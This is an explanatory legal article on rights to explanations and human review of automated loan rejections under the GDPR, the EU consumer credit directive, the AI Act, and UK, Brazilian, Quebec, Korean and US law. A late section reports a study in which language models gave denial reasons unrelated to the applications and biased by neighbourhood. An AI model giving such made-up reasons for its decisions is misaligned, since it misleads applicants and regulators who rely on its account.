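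Their comments on mortgages match several of the arguments above. One participant noted that gig workers, among others, may lack a long credit history, and another said that an employee can override a decision based only on data. But participants also worried about employees' prejudices and moods, and some expected an automated system to be faster and fairer.

When Bosri and colleagues made participants choose between accuracy and equal treatment in an automated mortgage system, 75% chose the more accurate options, even though these moderately or strongly favoured one group. Some supporters of human review might therefore change their minds if it made decisions less accurate. However, the scenario was about whether applicants would get a high or a low interest rate, so it does not show how people feel about a review after a rejection.

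The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public's preference for human decisions by government may eventually give way to demands for decisions by AI. Huq adds that an impersonal system can feel less humiliating than a stranger's judgement. This might well be true for someone who has to explain a long gap in employment.

### Four types of rule

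Lawmakers have responded to these concerns in different ways. Their rules fall into four types, and one statute can contain several of them.

| Type of rule | Lender's duty | Must a human take part? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction of solely automated decisions | Involve a human before deciding, unless an exception applies | Yes, outside the exceptions | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Review on request | Reconsider a rejection if the applicant asks | Often, but not always | Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law |
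| Human oversight by design | Use a system that people can monitor and override | Yes, but not in every case | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act |
| Reasons and model control | Explain rejections, or test and document the model | No | US adverse action notices |

Few rules require a human to check every rejection. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions comes closest, but it allows exceptions for consent, for decisions necessary for a contract and for decisions authorised by law. A lender that relies on consent or contract must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. An exception can therefore mean that a human reviews a rejection only on request, and an applicant who does not know about the right or use it may never get that review.

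Oversight by design does not guarantee the technician a review either. A lender's staff could watch for unusual patterns and be able to switch the system off without ever opening his file. Rules on reasons and model control come closest to what Huq wants, because they are meant to improve decisions without prescribing who makes them. Reasons can still help an individual. If the technician learned that the lender had rejected him because he had been in his current job for only four months, he would know what to correct.

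### Brazil, Quebec and South Korea

Brazil lets applicants request a review but does not guarantee that a human will carry it out. Article 20 of its data protection law, as published by Câmara dos Deputados (2018), covers solely automated decisions that affect a person's interests, including those that define their credit profile. Applicants can also ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures used. If the lender withholds this information as a trade secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination.

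An earlier version of Article 20 required a human to carry out the review, but President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. According to *LGPD é alterada e ganha uma Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, a blog post by the technology company Flowti, the government feared that the requirement would make existing business models unworkable. Congress upheld the veto, so another machine may do the review, according to Serpro, a state-owned technology company. For the technician, a second run with the same inputs would again give 30%, so an automated review would help him only if the lender first corrected his data or used a different model.

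This may change. TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a lower-house committee approved a bill that includes a right to human review of automated decisions. A broader AI bill has passed the Senate but was still before the lower house on 1 October 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

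Section 12.1 of Quebec's private-sector privacy law, in effect since September 2023, requires a company to tell people when it has made a decision about them exclusively by automated means. On request, the company must disclose the personal information it used and the main reasons for the decision. It must also let people present their views to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. The technician could therefore explain his gap to that employee, but only after the rejection and only if he came forward.

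South Korea gives people a right to refuse some automated decisions and a right to an explanation. Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act has let people refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties. The company must then stop applying the decision or take another step, such as having a human reconsider it, unless it has a good reason not to. The right to refuse does not cover decisions based on consent, a statute or the needs of a contract, so many loan applicants may be able to demand only an explanation. A separate law on credit information lets them submit favourable information about themselves and ask a financial company to recalculate an automated credit assessment. This would give the technician a way to correct his employment record without a human decision.

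## Rights to human review in the European Union and the United Kingdom

An applicant in the European Union can rely on several laws at once. The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions, a directive on consumer credit has added a right to a review, and the AI Act will regulate the scoring systems. Each law applies under different conditions, so a rejection that one does not cover may still fall under another. The technician is assumed to live in an EU country and to have applied as a private person. The United Kingdom's rules, which changed in 2026, are described afterwards.

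### The restriction in Article 22 of the GDPR

The technician's rejection falls under Article 22 because nobody at the lender looked at his file and the refusal affects him significantly. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Article 22 grants a "right not to be subject to" such decisions. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted the article as a prohibition in principle rather than a right that an applicant has to invoke. A company can therefore breach it even if the person affected never complains. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article.

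The prohibition has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The contract exception is the most convenient for lenders, but its reach is disputed. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities read "necessary" narrowly, so a lender has to consider whether a method that intrudes less on the applicant would work. The example lender already has employees who decide doubtful cases, which makes it harder to argue that it needs a machine for the rest, though it could reply that its staff cannot read every online application within minutes. Explicit consent must be freely given, and someone who cannot apply in any other way hardly has a choice.

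The dispute matters because a lender without a valid exception must involve a human before the rejection goes out, not only afterwards on request.

Article 22 gives the technician a procedure for challenging the rejection but no right to the loan. The lender has one month to respond to his request, or up to three if the case is complex, and normally cannot charge him.

### Credit scores as decisions

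Many lenders buy a score from a credit bureau and leave the last step to an employee. If only that step counted as the decision, Article 22 would not apply to most of these rejections. The credit bureau SCHUFA argued that only the last step counted in the case of OQ, a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her.

OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and wanted it to delete entries she considered wrong. The bureau told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to. The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ went to court, and the court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

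The Court answered yes, provided that the score plays a "determining role" in whether the applicant gets credit. It considered "decision" broad enough to cover calculating a default probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If the bank alone took the decision, the bureau would not have to explain its score. The bank would have to explain the decision, but it generally does not know how the bureau calculated the score.

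Under the judgment, each bureau now needs its own exception. A bureau normally has no contract with the applicant and may not have explicit consent, so it depends mainly on national law. Germany had a provision on using scores, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it also covered calculating them or was compatible with the GDPR.

Not every score is a decision, however, and the Court did not say what percentage of low-scoring applicants a lender must reject for the score to play a determining role. Suppose one bank rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, while another looks at their income and savings and rejects 60. The first bank's use of the score closely resembles the facts of the case, and the second's probably does not. The same score could then be an automated decision when the bureau sends it to one bank but not to the other, even though the bureau does not control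 how either bank uses it.

The technician's lender calculates his probability of default itself, and his credit file is only one of several inputs. His claim under Article 22 is therefore against the lender. If the lender had rejected everyone below a certain bureau score, he could probably have made a claim against the bureau as well.

### What a lender must explain

The technician can contest the rejection effectively only if he knows what led to it. The CJEU relied on this point in February 2025 in Case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a contract costing 10 euros a month to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit information company Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it.

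Dun & Bradstreet's explanation to CK made little sense. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it provided, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already complied, although the company had provided nothing new, so CK went to court again.

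The Vienna court appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the result.

The CJEU put more weight on whether CK could understand the answer. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the company cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The Court suggested that it may be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result.

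For the technician, such an explanation might be that the lender recorded four months in his current job and would have approved him if it had recorded three years, with everything else the same. He would then see that the system had treated him like an employee who had just changed jobs. He could not learn this from a letter that listed only "employment, income and credit history".

The explanation should arguably cover the 97% as well. The lender sends doubtful cases to an employee, and the technician's case did not go to one because of this figure, so the figure is part of the procedure the lender actually applied. The lender would also have to explain what the figure means.

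A company cannot refuse to disclose information to an applicant just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information it wants to protect to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU held that this requirement rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret.

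The technician can check his data separately. The GDPR's general right of access entitles him to a copy of the personal data the lender holds about him, including data the lender generated itself, such as a credit profile.

Before this judgment, in May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank 300,000 euros for failing to explain why its system had rejected an online credit card application. The customer had a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked for the reason, the bank described its scoring method in general terms but would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk, so he could not meaningfully contest the decision. In 2025 Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros for not adequately answering several customers who asked why its system had rejected their credit card applications despite their good credit standing.

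Both fines were for failing to explain rejections, not for making inaccurate ones. A lender can therefore break the law even when its model's decision is correct, though it can meet this particular duty by clearly explaining a mistaken rejection.

### The right to a review of a consumer loan

The right to human review in the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive covers more credit decisions than the GDPR's. Article 18(8) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) applies where the creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It omits the word "solely", which has caused many disputes about Article 22 of the GDPR. An applicant can therefore demand a review even if an employee made the final decision, as long as a computer processed personal data for the assessment.

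| How the lender reached the rejection | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 18(8) of the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Its system rejected the applicant without a human | Applies | Applies |
| An employee almost always followed a credit bureau's score | Applies to the bureau, and possibly to the lender | Applies |
| An employee weighed the model's estimate against other evidence | Does not apply | Applies |
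| An employee worked from paper documents alone | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The directive calls the right "human intervention" and divides it into three parts. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. He can give the lender his point of view. He can also request a review of the assessment and the loan decision.

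The last part matters because a lender could otherwise confirm the decision without questioning the estimate behind it. A reviewer who only checked whether the technician's 30% was above the 11.8% cut-off would always get the same answer. A review of the assessment has to examine the 30% itself, along with the four months and any income figure that the lender projected from a single bad month.

The text is not entirely clear about who carries out the review. Its third part refers only to a review "by the creditor", which could in theory mean running the model again. But the opening words provide for human intervention, and Article 18(9) refers to a "right to human assessment", so a purely automated review would be hard to defend. Brazil's law no longer contains any such wording.

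Article 18(8) has no exception for consent, contracts or clear-cut cases. Under Article 18(9), the lender must inform applicants of a rejection without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell them that the assessment was automated, that they have a right to human assessment, and how they can contest the decision. This should help people who would not otherwise know about the right. But Article 18 sets no deadline for the review and does not require anyone from outside the lender to take part.

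The article also sets standards that a reviewer can apply. The assessment must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, which the lender must verify appropriately. It must not rely exclusively on the applicant's credit history, and the lender may not use social networks as an outside source. The lender also has to document its procedure and the information it used, so a reviewer should be able to see what went into the model. The technician could argue that four months in the current job, though accurate, is not relevant information about someone who works on short contracts.

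But the directive also limits what a reviewer can do. A lender may make a loan only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations under the agreement. The directive does not set a percentage for "likely", so a 70% chance of repayment might satisfy the ordinary meaning of the word even though the lender requires 88.2% for commercial reasons. A reviewer can therefore approve the technician on better evidence, but not out of sympathy. The lender cannot later cancel the loan on the ground that it did the assessment badly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information, so reviewers may well be cautious.

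#### Loans outside the directive

The European Parliament and Council capped the loans covered by the directive at 100,000 euros, well above the technician's 10,000 euros. The directive also covers loans below 200 euros and "buy now, pay later" schemes in which a third party finances the purchase. Member states may exempt some of these small or free loans from certain rules on advertising and contract information, but the preamble does not list the creditworthiness assessment among those rules.

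The directive does not cover mortgages or loans for buying property, but it does cover renovation loans above 100,000 euros that are not secured on property. It also excludes rental agreements without an option to buy, and short deferred payments that a seller offers without interest or a third-party lender. To be excluded, these deferred payments must normally be due within 50 days, or within 14 days at certain large online sellers. A separate directive on mortgage credit requires the lender to tell a rejected applicant if the decision was based on automated processing, but it contains no comparable right to human review.

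For freelancers, the most important restriction is that the directive protects only consumers, meaning people who borrow for purposes outside their trade or profession. If the technician wanted the 10,000 euros for a lighting desk to use at work, he would probably lose the right to a review under Article 18. He would keep his rights under the GDPR, which protects individuals whether they borrow for private or professional reasons.

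#### National laws

A directive takes effect mainly through national legislation. Member states had to adopt their laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. France adopted an ordinance in September 2025 and Italy adopted a legislative decree at the end of that year, but several states missed the deadline.

If a country is late in adopting a national law to implement the directive, an applicant there may be unable to rely on Article 18(8) against his bank, because individuals generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. National courts would still have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the applicant might have a claim against the state. Once states have adopted their laws, the content should be much the same everywhere, because the directive does not let them depart from the rules it harmonises. They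 may extend those rules, for example to loans above 100,000 euros.

### Credit scoring under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. It classifies AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. European Commission guidelines exclude some simple statistical methods from the definition of AI, so a lender with a traditional scorecard might argue that the Act does not apply. The example lender would find this difficult to argue because its model uses many decision trees trained on past loans.

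The AI Act's high-risk rules could help people with unusual employment histories before they apply for a loan. Developers must use training data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people lenders will use the system on, and must design the system so that humans can oversee it (Article 14). Lenders must tell applicants that they use such a system and, before first using it, assess how it could affect applicants' fundamental rights. These duties do not entitle rejected applicants to a review of their own cases.

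They also do not apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the rules for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's final approval in June, and according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the postponement has been in force since July. Even in December 2027, the rules will generally cover a system that a lender already uses only once its design changes significantly.

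Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation from a company that used a high-risk system to reach a decision about them. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Like the directive, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, but it gives no right to a review.

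Loan applicants probably cannot use this right against a lender yet. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter on high-risk systems, so its starting date of 2 August 2026 appears unchanged. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in that chapter. A lender could therefore argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. For an ordinary consumer loan, the GDPR and the directive will usually do so. Article 86 could eventually matter more for a mortgage or a business loan where an employee made the final decision.

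### The proposal to relax Article 22

The postponement came from the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part of the package would amend the GDPR, and it originally included a new version of Article 22. The new version would have made clear that a lender could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision, which would have settled the dispute about necessity in the lenders' favour. The example lender could have kept its automated rejections without explaining why its employees handled only the doubtful cases.

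EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, deleted the amendment in its first compromise text and left Article 22 unchanged. The Council's June working document, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), includes a detailed list of the remaining GDPR changes that does not mention Article 22.

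The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) describes its main changes to the GDPR, and Article 22 is not among them. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. The change to Article 22 could therefore return during the negotiations. As of December 2026, the original article applies in full.

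A less prominent part of the package might affect rejected applicants, such as a technician who asks for all his data because he does not yet know where the mistake lies. The GDPR already lets a company refuse excessive requests, and the Council's first draft would have added requests made with an abusive intention. EDRi warns that this would directly affect how people exercise their rights under Articles 15 to 22, and wants the law to state that a broad or exploratory request is not abusive in itself. In June the Council's presidency declined to let companies refuse a request merely because they had "reasonable grounds to believe" it was abusive.

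### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. For most data, UK lenders no longer need one of the three exceptions to fully automate a decision. They still need a lawful basis for processing the data, but this can now be their own legitimate interests.

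Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or trade union membership. They could apply to a lender that analyses bank transactions, for example, if its model used payments to a union. The lender would then need the applicant's explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground together with a substantial public interest.

For ordinary data, the new law requires safeguards when a lender makes a significant decision solely by automated means. The lender must give applicants information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rights closely resemble those that an EU lender must grant when it relies on a contract or consent. The main loss for applicants is the right to object to the automation itself.

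The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. An applicant should therefore keep the safeguards when an employee merely passes on the model's output. The government can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

The UK has no counterpart to Article 18(8) of the EU directive, which was adopted after the UK left the EU. If a British loan officer weighs the model's estimate against other evidence and then rejects the technician, the UK provisions give the technician no right to have that decision reviewed. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but are not bound by it. It is unclear how they would treat a credit bureau whose score in effect decides whether a loan is granted.

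Under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, a lender that rejects an application for consumer credit because of information from a credit bureau must generally tell the applicant this and name the bureau. The applicant can then obtain their file and have mistakes corrected. Since June 2026, organisations must also have a procedure for data protection complaints and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days.

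### What the technician can demand today

Suppose the technician wanted the loan for private purposes and the lender rejected him in December 2026, in a country that has put the directive into national law. The lender should already have told him that it used automated processing and how he can obtain a human assessment. If the letter includes neither, he can still make his demands.

It would help him to first ask the lender for an explanation and a copy of his data. Without them, he might spend his effort on the gap in his record when the problem was that he had been in his current job for only four months. The GDPR supports both requests, and the directive gives him a second basis for requesting the explanation.

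The GDPR then entitles him to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed, if necessary with a supplementary statement. The lender might see nothing to correct, because the four months are accurate, but the applicant could add the eleven contracts, the 54 months of work in six years, his yearly income and the reason for the gap. Tax assessments and letters from the two theatres that keep hiring him would make these facts easier to verify.

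With this evidence he can demand that a person at the lender review both the estimate and the rejection. He does not have to prove that the model was wrong, and the lender cannot use the system's 97% confidence as a reason to refuse the review. The reviewer may still conclude that he is too great a risk.

The applicant can demand a copy of his file from the credit bureau and have any errors in it corrected. He could demand an explanation and a human review of the bureau's score only if the score had largely determined the rejection.

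If the lender ignores him, he can complain free of charge to his country's data protection authority, which can order the lender to comply and impose a fine. He can also go to court, and the directive requires member states to offer consumers an out-of-court procedure for disputes about credit. A contested case can take years. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's judgment, after which the case went back to the court in Wiesbaden.

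His position would be weaker if he had wanted the loan for his business, if the lender had rejected him before 20 November 2026, or if his country had not yet adopted its law. He would then have to rely mainly on the GDPR, which would still be enough because no human took part in the rejection. If an employee had considered the file and actually made the decision, he could still get a copy of his data and have any missing information added, but the lender would probably not have to look at his application again.

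## Reasons for denial and human review in the United States

If the technician had applied to a lender in the United States, federal law would have entitled him to the reasons for his rejection, but it would not have given him a general right to have a person reconsider the decision. Colorado grants that right for decisions made from 1 January 2027, and California's privacy rules grant a narrower one from the same date. Suppose the technician lives in Colorado and asks for 10,000 dollars, with the rest of his file unchanged.

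### The adverse action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. It also requires them to send rejected applicants an adverse action notice. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders generally have 30 days after receiving a completed application to send the notice. It must either state the specific reasons for the rejection or tell applicants that they have 60 days to request those reasons.

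This duty is the same whether an employee, a simple scorecard or a machine-learning model made the decision. It also covers business loans, although the details vary with the size of the business. So the technician would be entitled to reasons even if he wanted the loan to buy a lighting desk for work.

Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal reasons for a denial. The lender cannot just cite its internal standards or state that the applicant did not reach the required score. A letter to the technician stating only that the system was 97% confident would also be insufficient, because it would not identify what in his record led to the rejection.

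The official commentary on Regulation B describes one way to find the principal reasons for a denial based on a scoring system. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed. Suppose a scorecard gives the technician 10 points for length of employment, 35 for income and 48 for credit history, while applicants who barely passed average 45, 40 and 50. He falls short by 35, 5 and 2 points, so length of employment is the main reason.

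The example lender's model uses decision trees and awards no points, so the lender has to estimate how much each input raised the default probability. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results. But when inputs overlap, as months in the current job and number of recent employers do, two reasonable methods can rank them differently.

### Whether "length of employment" is specific enough

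Regulation B comes with a sample notice on which lenders can tick reasons such as "length of employment" and "temporary or irregular employment". Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". On this reading, "length of employment" would be enough for the technician.

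However, the stated reasons must also accurately describe what the lender considered. The technician could easily take "length of employment" to mean his whole work record and write to the lender about the gap. If the reason were "only four months in current job," he would know what to address.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has issued two circulars on the reasons lenders must give for rejections. In the first, from 2022, it explained that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific reasons for a rejection. In the second, from 2023, it warned that ticking the closest reason on the sample form is not enough if that reason does not reflect the actual one. In one of its examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of his profession. Telling him that his projected income is insufficient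 would probably break the law, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of its effect on income.

The technician's case depends on which input the model used. If it used months in his current job, "length of employment" is probably a lawful reason to give, though not a very helpful one. If it lowered his score because he was a freelancer, "length of employment" would be wrong, and "temporary or irregular employment" might still be too broad.

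Circulars are only guidance, and the CFPB can withdraw them, as it did with 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But lenders would gain little if it withdrew these two, because ECOA and Regulation B themselves require specific and accurate reasons.

An individual applicant can enforce that requirement by suing under ECOA for actual losses and punitive damages of up to 10,000 dollars. But if the lender has given accurate reasons, federal law does not require it to consider the applicant's reply. The technician can send proof of his eleven contracts and ask the lender to reconsider, but it can refuse or invite him to apply again.

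### Errors in the credit file

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires a lender that relied even partly on a credit bureau's report to name the bureau and explain that the bureau did not make the decision. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy of his file, and he can dispute any information that is inaccurate or incomplete. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate and must correct or delete whatever it cannot verify.

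This procedure would not help the technician much, because the four months came from his own application form and are accurate. It would be more useful if the lender had bought his employment record from a company that collects payroll data, since the FCRA generally covers such companies too. If that record showed only three of his eleven contracts because small theatres had not reported the others, he could dispute it as incomplete. The company would then have to correct its record, but the law would not require the lender to reconsider the loan.

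### Employment records and discrimination

ECOA does not prohibit lenders from treating people less favourably because they are freelancers. Regulation B forbids a lender to disregard income just because it comes from part-time work, but the lender may consider how likely any income is to continue. The lender must not assume that a woman will have children and therefore earn less.

A lending rule about employment history can affect one sex or ethnic group more than another, even if it mentions neither sex nor ethnicity. Women more often leave work to look after relatives, so a model that penalises employment gaps may reject more women who would have repaid. The doctrine of *disparate impact* treats such a rule as discrimination, even if nobody intended it, unless the lender has a sufficient business reason for the rule and no less harmful alternative would serve the same purpose.

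In November 2025 the CFPB proposed changes to Regulation B based on the view that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. Without such claims, an applicant would have to prove that the lender intended to discriminate. That would be very difficult for the kinds of error described earlier, such as when a poorly chosen input leads a lender to misjudge people with gaps in their work record, because lenders rarely make these errors on purpose. Disparate impact claims remain available for home loans because the Supreme Court recognised them in 2015 under a separate law, the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB's proposal did not change the duty to give reasons.

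Those reasons, if true, may therefore be the first sign of a problem. If many rejected women's notices mentioned employment gaps, a lender or regulator could test whether gaps predict default in that group.

### When a language model picks the reasons

Some lenders are adding language models to their systems, and a model that writes fluent explanations can easily give a reason that played no part in the decision. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-source models on real mortgage applications. Each model had to approve or deny the application and, for a denial, choose from the nine standard reasons that US lenders report to regulators.

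The study used 2023 records of 8,373 loan applications that lenders had denied after running them through automated underwriting systems. The applications came from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations in five states. For each one, the study created a second version that kept the income, loan and debts but used the figures for a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two neighbourhoods had similar incomes relative to the area. With four sets of instructions, this produced 267,936 evaluations.

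Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The gap averaged 12 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. It was widest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points, so an audit of its decisions alone would have found almost nothing. But among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it denied in both versions, it gave "Other" as the reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions. Agarwal and colleagues consider an unexplained "Other" close to the limit of what Regulation B permits, because the applicant has nothing to correct or dispute.

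Some of the specific reasons had no basis in the application. The finance model cited credit history for 52.6% of the denied applications from Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, and for 45.9% of the versions with a White neighbourhood. The prompt contained no information about credit history, so both figures should have been zero.

The models' reasons also overlapped little with those of the lenders who made the original decisions. Agarwal and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of reasons that both gave by the number that either gave. If a lender cited only debt and a model cited debt, collateral and credit history, the overlap would be one third. The average overlap ranged from 0.21 to 0.40.

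Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. An instruction to ignore the neighbourhood reduced Llama-3.1-8B's gap from 12 to 5.6 points but slightly increased Qwen's. Telling Qwen to comply with ECOA raised its gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. With the ECOA instruction, minority neighbourhoods also received "Other" as a reason significantly more often in 35 of 60 comparisons across the four models, up from 20.

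These results probably overstate the problem at actual lenders. The models had no credit scores, savings or employment records, so they may have relied more on the neighbourhood. They were also much smaller than the leading models of 2026, and the study did not use the prompt format they were trained on. Still, the study gives lenders a good reason to take the content of a notice from the scoring model itself. A language model that received only the technician's application and the word "rejected" could cite his credit history, and he would then waste time disputing a file that had nothing to do with the decision.

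### Colorado's right to a human review

Colorado passed a broad law on AI decisions in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), and the governor signed it on 14 May 2026. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, so a loan applicant rejected in December 2026 cannot use it.

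The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers lending, along with areas such as employment, housing and insurance. Its requirements apply when an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, even if the system does not make the decision alone. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking the applicant.

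The state's attorney general has made this trigger easier to prove. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter article on hiring, reports that the attorney general adopted detailed rules on 19 November. Under these rules, a score or recommendation is presumed to have influenced the decision if someone at the company looked at it before or while deciding. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that its employee genuinely assessed other information.

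The technician would easily meet the test, because the system rejected him without human involvement. He would probably also meet it if a loan officer had seen the 30% and then made the decision. In that respect, the Colorado law goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR and is closer to the EU's consumer credit directive.

The law also treats an approval as an adverse outcome if the lender offers the loan at an interest rate so much higher than other borrowers' that it effectively denies the applicant credit.

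#### Notices and deadlines

A lender must tell applicants before the decision that it uses such a system, and can do so with a prominent public notice. After an adverse outcome, it must explain the decision and the system's role in plain language, and tell applicants about their rights to correction and review. On request, it must name the system and its developer and disclose the types and sources of the personal data it used.

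| Step | Lender's deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision and the applicant's rights | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for more information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the review | 45 days |

The law itself sets the first deadline, and Staney reports the others from the adopted rules. If the lender took the full 30 days to explain the rejection and the technician asked for a review that same day, he could wait 75 days for the result. But he would know when the lender was late, unlike an applicant relying on the EU's directive.

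Lenders already send federal adverse action notices, and the law lets them use the same notice for Colorado if it contains everything the state requires. A standard notice that lists "length of employment" would not describe the model's role or explain how to obtain a review. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August 2026 draft rules also required the principal reasons for the outcome and did not allow generic references to internal policies, much as Regulation B does.

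#### Correcting the data

An applicant can ask to have personal data corrected if they are factually incorrect or materially inaccurate. The law sets aside some of the exceptions in the state's general privacy law for these requests, but a lender might still argue that one of the remaining exceptions covers its data.

The right to a correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. The technician could not demand that the lender change his 30%, and the four months in his current job are correct. If the lender had multiplied one bad month's income by twelve, the technician could argue that the resulting $12,000 a year was materially inaccurate, though the lender might answer that the figure was a prediction. The right to a review is therefore more useful to him than the right to a correction.

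### When a lender in Colorado may decline a review

The law requires a lender to offer a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This limit does not apply to the notices or to the correction of data, so a lender that refuses a review must still explain the rejection. The words "to the extent" suggest that a lender might sometimes have to offer a shorter review instead of none.

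The law does not define commercial reasonableness, and a narrow definition could make the right almost useless. The example lender earns an average of 52 dollars from a correctly approved freelancer. If a review were reasonable only when it cost less than that, the lender could refuse nearly every request. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this, since it expressly included lending.

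The attorney general therefore had to fill the gap. The August draft contained a presumption about commercial reasonableness that used the term "basic human need", according to a comment letter by SIFMA (2026), the US securities industry's trade association. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2 December 2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request.

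The law does not list a model's confidence as a ground for refusing a review. A lender might raise it indirectly by arguing that it is unreasonable to pay for reviews that will almost never change the outcome. The technician could reply that no one can tell from the 97% how a review of evidence the model did not use would end.

### What lenders and consumer groups wanted

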